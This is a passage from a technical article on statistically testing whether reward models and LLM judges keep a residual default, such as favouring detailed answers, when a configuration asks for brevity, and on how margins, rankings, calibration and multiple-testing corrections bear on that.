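| 1,000 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Using ten times as many prompts hardly improves the estimate, while using four times as many configuration pairs reduces the error by more than a third. A larger benchmark can also be more misleading, because the calculated error shrinks much faster than the real one, as the final column shows.

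*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in real evaluations. In the safety and political ideology evaluations, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than standard errors that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. In the safety data, differences between three judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the estimated average, while prompt wording accounted for less than half a percent. Wording may matter more in a swap, where the configuration is supposed to change the verdict.

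Differences between judges are an important source of error for a claim about judges in general, but they are irrelevant to a claim about a default in one particular reward model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that collecting more items does not reduce the error from disagreement between judges. Similarly, for configurations, v is part of the result if a developer will only ever use four fixed texts, but it is a source of error if the claim is about requests for brevity in general. In that case, four pairs are too few to estimate its variance well.

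For rankings without margins, a logistic mixed model can predict which answer wins:

log-odds that the detailed answer wins = d + s × z

Here z is +1 when the configuration asks for detail and −1 when it asks for brevity, and both d and s can vary between prompts and configuration pairs. The outcome variable should be which answer wins, not whether the ranking is correct. A default on an item makes the same answer win under both configurations, which a random effect for that item can represent. But the reward model is then right under one configuration and wrong under the other, and an ordinary random effect can't represent that negative correlation.

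*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports two ways mixed models can fail without an obvious warning. First, with weakly clustered yes/no data, the software may estimate the variance between clusters as exactly zero and then treat the data as unclustered. The second appeared in a comparison of six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a term for the subject but none for the individual question, the standard error of a difference between language models was 0.0157. Adding a term for the question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a direct paired comparison. An analysis of swaps can guard against these problems by including a term for the pair of answers and checking the result against a cluster bootstrap.

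### Testing many configurations

A developer may test for defaults in length, warmth, formality and a dozen other traits. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real defaults, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. The risk is smaller when the tests are related, but still considerable. Mandujano Reyes simulated six pairwise comparisons among four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19 percent of simulations.

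The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, and it lowered that rate to 4 percent. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead aims to limit the expected share of false positives among the results it flags.

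Suppose tests of five traits give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20. Bonferroni yields one significant default, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Holm suits a published claim that a model has a particular default. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false alarm leads only to an extra follow-up experiment. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models in orthodontics, uses McNemar tests with Holm's adjustment and reports the intra-cluster correlation from a logistic mixed model.

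### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of formal testing to reward models. It tested 26 models with ten changes that should not affect which response is better. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link, and five altered the responses, for example by substituting synonyms or translating them.

For each pair of responses, the method calculates the model's confidence in the better one, which is its Bradley-Terry probability. It subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before. The mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation is the effect size. A sign-flip permutation test supplies the p-value:

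p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random versions, and c is the number whose test statistic is at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to both prevents a p-value of zero, which a finite number of random versions cannot justify. Under this method, a model is unsuitable only if the p-value is low enough and the effect size exceeds a chosen tolerance, so a trivial effect in a huge dataset does not make a model unsuitable.

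To correct for many tests, Zang and colleagues adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They divide each test's significance threshold by the estimated probability that there is no real effect. If half the changes to responses in a group seem to have real effects, that group's thresholds double.

On ordinary chat prompts, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models and synonyms lowered that of 20, while extra spaces around punctuation affected only three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model used in the demographic rescoring experiment, showed no significant drop under any of the five prompt changes. Its effect sizes were 0.35 for synonyms and 0.44 for translation. Some of the drops in confidence may be reasonable, since translation can blur a real difference between two responses.

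These are control tests, but the method also works for a configuration swap. The request for detail replaces the original data, and the request for brevity replaces the changed data. For each request, the analyst calculates the model's confidence in the answer that the request favours. If the model fully reverses its preference when the request changes, the two confidences are equal, so a consistent difference between them indicates a default.

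Reward Auditor tests only for a fall in confidence, so it never marks a rise as significant, however large. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had an effect size of −0.49 when the responses gained Markdown formatting, one of the largest for that change, but the result is not marked as significant. A swap would need a two-sided test, because an unexpected default matters as much as an expected one.

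Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts the results of training. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on altered data. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the language model trained on altered data beat the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is this strong partly because they chose reward models at the extremes. If the win rates separated the two groups perfectly but were randomly ordered within each, the correlation would still be about −0.76.

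### Showing that little default remains

A non-significant test result does not show that a reward model has no default. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the belief that it does one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Suppose that in 100 swaps the detailed answer wins both times in 14 and the terse answer wins both times in 8. McNemar's statistic is 1.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the directional default is 6 points, with an interval from −3 to 15, so a substantial default is still possible.

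As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no statistical procedure can confirm an effect of exactly zero. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. For a limit of 5 points, one test must reject a default of 5 points or more towards detail, and the other must reject one of 5 points or more towards brevity. Both tests reject at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval for the default lies entirely between −5 and +5.

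The 100 swaps fail the test because their 90 percent interval runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points. A study of 1,600 independent swaps, with 184 repeated wins for the detailed answer and 168 for the terse one, passes because its interval runs from about −1 to 3 points.

Researchers should set the limit before the experiment, based on the intended use. If half of a developer's users ask for brevity and half for detail, a directional default of 5 points means the detailed answer wins 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50. That may be harmless for choosing between two answers once, but not for training that repeats the choice millions of times.

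Such limits require large samples. To detect a directional default of size δ in 80 percent of experiments, Miller's sample-size formula becomes approximately:

n = 7.85 × (share of swaps with a repeated winner) / δ²

When 40 percent of swaps have repeated winners, as in the 400-swap example, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,250 independent swaps. With 400 swaps, the test can reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more. If some repeated winners are noise, averaging several runs of each swap reduces the number of swaps needed. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce this noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variance between questions.

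The average default can pass an equivalence test even when defaults on individual items cancel out. With enough swaps, the even split of 80 and 80 would pass, although the same answer wins both times in 40 percent of swaps. Claiming that little default remains therefore also requires showing that the variation between items is within a set limit.

The claim also holds only for the settings tested. When three-quarters of its training data was harmful, Kaplan's main model differed in self-interest by −1.2 points (interval −3.2 to 1.4) from a version trained only on correct advice. That interval fits within ±5 points, although Kaplan did not set this limit in advance. The model reasoned before each answer in that test, and with reasoning switched off, the same weights gave a difference of −30 points. A judge that shows no default when it reasons step by step therefore needs a separate test if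 the developer plans to switch reasoning off to save money.

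## Choosing between margins and rankings

The directional default counts which answer scored higher, while the mean of d averages by how much, so the two can give different results for the same reward model. For example, if s = 2.0 and d = 1.0 on every swap, the margins show a default but the rankings don't.

### What each kind of metric ignores

Flip rates, joint accuracy and other ranking metrics depend only on which response scored higher. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect these metrics, even if the change differs between the two configurations, because each ranking compares responses scored under the same configuration. An experimenter can therefore compare a scalar model whose scores run from −20 to 20 with a judge that grades from 1 to 5. The drawback is that a 0.01-point lead counts the same as a 3-point lead.

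The size of a margin does carry information. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's real conversations with chatbots, found that accuracy rose steadily as it restricted the test to pairs with larger score differences. But margins also depend on the scale of the scores:

| Change to the scores | Rankings | s and d | d/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant under one configuration | same | same | same |
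| Double every score | same | doubled | same |
| Double the scores under one configuration only | same | different | different |
| Square every score (all positive) | same | different | different |

The effect in the third row can make a model appear to have a default when it has none. A model with margins of +2 and −2 reverses fully. If its scores were twice as spread out under the request for detail, the margins would be +4 and −2, and d would rise from 0 to 1 without any change in the rankings.

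### What a default costs when the average ranking reverses

Individual margins vary around their average. If this variation is normal with a standard deviation of σ, the right answer wins with these probabilities:

asks for detail: Φ((s + d) / σ)

asks for brevity: Φ((s − d) / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table uses s = 2 and σ = 1.5.

| | Asks for detail | Asks for brevity | Average |
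|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 1 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| No default | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With the default, people who ask for brevity get the wrong answer a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. Accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points for people who ask for detail but falls by 16 for people who ask for brevity. The loss is larger than the gain because Φ flattens as the margin grows, so further increases in the margin improve accuracy less.

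An experimenter who averaged the margins and then checked only their signs would see +3 and −1 and record a success. Counting the individual rankings reveals the problem, since accuracy differs by 23 points between the configurations, but only because the margins vary enough for some rankings to go wrong. With σ = 0.3, the right answer would win more than 99.9 percent of the time under both configurations. When the pairs in a test are well separated, rankings can therefore miss a default that would matter on less clear-cut pairs, and only the sizes of the margins would show it.

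### Putting margins on a common scale

Dividing d by the standard deviation of the model's margins removes the unit of measurement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) normalises its reward models for a similar reason. It compares the models' reward variances, and multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c².

The normalised default depends on which pairs are used to compute the standard deviation. If they are the swapped pairs, the standard deviation partly reflects how strongly the model follows its configuration. For example, if every swap gives margins of +3 and −1, the standard deviation is 2 and the normalised default is 0.5. If the model followed its configurations twice as strongly, the margins would be +5 and −3, and the normalised default would fall to 0.25 with d unchanged. Using a separate set of ordinary comparisons, the same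 for every model, avoids this problem. But a model that gives the two responses in those comparisons nearly equal scores will still appear to have a large default.

A benchmark can also compare two gaps from the same model, which needs no outside scale. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score on these questions depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on these questions, while a model with a lower average scored 90.6. A swap test can similarly check whether the following component is larger than the spread among several equally brief answers.

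The ratio d/s also cancels a shared scale, but it is unstable when s is small, and it doesn't show when both components are weak. A model with s = 0.02 and d = 0.01 has the same ratio as one with s = 2 and d = 1. With σ = 1.5, the first model's accuracy would be 50.8 percent under one configuration and 50.3 percent under the other, which is close to chance.

For judges, the log-odds of the verdict tokens can serve as a margin. Suppose a judge answers "A" for the detailed response or "B" for the terse one. It gives "A" a probability of 95 percent when the request is for detail and 60 percent when the request is for brevity. Its most likely verdict is "A" both times, but the log-odds are +2.9 and +0.4, so s is about 1.3 and d about 1.7.

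This requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. It also gives great weight to extremes, since moving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds 2.3 to the log-odds. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict is often nearly certain by the final token, so a single run is weak evidence of how close the decision was.

The probabilities may also be badly calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's confidence as the training reward for a small language model and compared that reward with an answer key on 25,600 sampled answers per run. A calibrated reading of the judge's decision tracked true accuracy about twice as closely as a softmax judge did. Those answers were either right or wrong, so the result may not apply to preferences that depend on a configuration.

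*WildReward* calibrates scalar margins by fitting a sigmoid curve with two parameters, a and b, on half of its labelled pairs. On the other half, the predicted confidence differed from actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. Calibration like this could put several reward models on one scale. But if the analyst always enters the detailed answer first in a swap, the constant b can absorb the model's average lean towards detail, and the calibrated margins will show no default. Leaving b out or randomising which answer comes first prevents this.

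Calibration is also no substitute for checking the rankings. In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

### Ties and coarse grades

A judge's accuracy can change considerably depending on how ties between whole-number grades are counted. If a judge gets 120 of 200 rankings right, gets 40 wrong and ties on 40, its accuracy is 60 percent with ties as errors, 70 percent with ties as half right, and 75 percent with ties excluded. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a scalar model as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which avoids penalising a model for choosing when people would not.

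Excluding ties in the judge's scores from a swap can hide a default. Suppose a judge scores the detailed answer 4 and the terse answer 3 when asked to favor detail, but scores both 4 when asked to favor brevity. In the tie, the judge's default preference for detail has exactly offset the request for brevity. Dropping the tie leaves only the correct ranking under the request for detail. Counting it as half a win for each answer keeps the evidence of the default.

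When margins come from coarse grades, rounding can erase a default of 0.3 points on one item and turn it into a full point on another. Averaging over many items recovers some of the detail, unless the grades bunch at the top. If both answers always get 5 out of 5, the average margin is zero whichever one the judge prefers. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, produces a finer score. A judge that gives 4 a probability of 60 percent and 3 a probability of 40 percent has an expected grade of 3.6. These probabilities need the same caution as verdict log-odds.

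### Selecting the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores within one configuration. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however narrow the margins. For an imperfect model, accuracy on pairs only roughly predicts how well best-of-N will work, because the selected response has to outscore every other candidate.

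The noise example shows how the two differ. Suppose the noise is independent for each response, and a developer who wants brevity samples eight terse and eight detailed answers. A detailed answer gets the top score about 1.5 percent of the time without a default and about 13 percent of the time with a default of 1. Both rates are lower than in a single pair, but the default now multiplies the failure rate by nine instead of three.

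*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models both on pairs and on lists in which the best response had to outscore all the others. List scores generally correlated better than pair scores with the quality of the answers the models selected from five candidates. This supports testing a swap with several responses on each side if the developer plans to use best-of-N.

### Training with reinforcement learning

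Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the configuration is part of the prompt, this normalization cancels both the arbitrary constant and the reward model's scale. But as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* notes, a preference among the responses remains.

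Dividing by the standard deviation can even magnify a small error. Suppose the configuration asks for brevity, but the reward model scores detailed answers 2.7 and terse ones 2.3. In a group of two detailed and two terse answers, the standardised rewards are +1 for the detailed answers and −1 for the terse ones. These values would be the same if the detailed answers led by 4.0 instead of 0.4, so a reward model that narrowly fails to reverse its preference trains the policy (the language model in training) as strongly as one that fails by a wide margin.

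When responses also vary for other reasons, the size of the lead matters again. With the noise from the earlier example and equal numbers of each kind of answer, the right answers have these average leads after standardisation:

| | Asks for detail | Asks for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 1 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| No default | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The default therefore weakens the training signal for brevity by more than a third, although terse answers still score higher on average. Methods that subtract a mean without dividing by the spread keep the original leads of 3 and 1, so the training signal is three times as strong for the request for detail as for the request for brevity.

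A narrow margin can also stall training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified policy trained with exact gradients. The best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, the policy first concentrated on it and then took a long time to shift to the best one. When the mediocre output also earned −1, the policy shifted directly to the best one.

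By analogy, a policy that rarely writes terse answers could get stuck writing detailed ones if the reward model's default makes detailed answers score only slightly lower. Ranking metrics would not reveal the problem, because every ranking would be correct. It is less certain how far this applies to GRPO on a full language model, since the analysis uses unstandardised rewards and a single prompt.

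An arbitrary constant in the rewards also causes problems for methods that compare raw rewards across configurations. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* describes one such method, which tries to equalise the mean rewards of responses to two prompts. It corrects each response's reward in proportion to the gap between the means multiplied by how far the response lies above or below its own group's mean. In the group with the higher mean, this penalises the better responses. If the gap comes from an arbitrary constant, the penalty is unjustified, and if the gap is large enough, the penalty outweighs the ordinary reward and trains the policy towards worse responses.

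### Which measure predicts downstream results

In 2024, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the quality of the language models trained with them. In later work, accuracy was also a better guide to selecting responses than to training. Malik and colleagues report that accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlates strongly with best-of-N results, but in reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model could still give poor results if it was built on a different family of language models from the policy.

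Razin and colleagues compared accuracy with reward variance, a measure of how far apart a reward model scores the policy's likely responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with different reward models, using another reward model to stand in for human judgement. After one pass through the data, the correlations with the improvement in quality were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
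| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative values for accuracy come largely from one reward model that the experimenters built to rank perfectly while barely separating the scores. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship varies with the choice of models. The experiment still shows that training can be slow even when the rankings are perfect. High variance doesn't guarantee the best language model either. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and another one produced a better language model.

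Shang and colleagues ran a broader test with 13 reward models and four language models. They also tried a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations for all versions stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

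For generative reward models, the reasons behind a verdict may matter more than the margin. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with training results, while a score that also considered the model's stated rationale correlated at 0.95. However, the models' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, a narrow range that makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect.

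The benchmark by Ma and colleagues comes closest to configurable preferences, because each pair differs mainly in whether it suits a particular user. Accuracy on it had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues call their benchmark's accuracy a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, however, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The models also scored the pairs without seeing the user's profile, so the comparison does not test how well they follow one.

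None of these experiments measured d or joint accuracy on configuration swaps, so it is still unknown which of the two better predicts the effects of a residual default. For training, the evidence favours combining rankings with some measure of separation, calculated on responses from the policy that the developer will train.

### Reporting a margin change and a flip together

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, combine both kinds of information in a training method. They edit the preferred response to remove surface features such as headings, padding or a confident tone, and leave the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. For each edit, they record how far the margin moved, Δ, and whether the edited response now loses, F, which is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The sensitivity score is:

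sensitivity = average Δ + μ × average F

The weight μ sets how much a flip counts. Training pairs with high sensitivity then get less influence on the reward model, down to a tenth of the normal weight.

Δ measures how much a style edit changes the margin, and F records whether the edit reverses the ranking. If an edit lowers a margin from 3.0 to 0.4, Δ is 2.6 but F is 0, because the ranking stays the same. If it lowers a margin from 0.3 to −0.1, Δ is only 0.4 but F is 1, because the ranking reverses.

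With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, from 41.3 to 50.0 percent. When sensitivity scores were calculated only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5 percent. Liu and colleagues do not report the value of μ or test the two terms separately, so the gain doesn't show that using both terms is better than using one.

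Three features of the score would need to change for a configuration swap. First, Δ is in the reward model's own units. At the paper's settings, a shift of 0.9 reduces a pair to the minimum weight, and a model with larger scores would reach that point sooner. Second, Δ has no sign, so it cannot show which response the default favours. Third, F depends only on whether the edited response loses, so it also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly before the edit. A swap also has the opposite aim, because the margin should move when the configuration changes. Keeping the signed d, s and the two rankings separate makes a strong default visible even when the model follows the configuration strongly enough to outweigh it.

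The table matches each purpose to the figures that bear on it most directly.

| Purpose | Metric |
|---|---|
| Compare different models or judges | Joint accuracy and directional default, with ties as half |
| Find a default before it changes rankings | Mean d, divided by the spread of margins on a shared reference set |
| Select the best of N samples | How often the top-scoring response suits the configuration, at that N |
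| Train with GRPO | Standardised lead of suitable responses under each configuration, on the policy's own samples |
| Train on rewards that keep their scale | s and d in the model's own units, plus reward variance on the policy's own samples |
| Pool rewards across configurations | Change in the mean score of the same responses between configurations |
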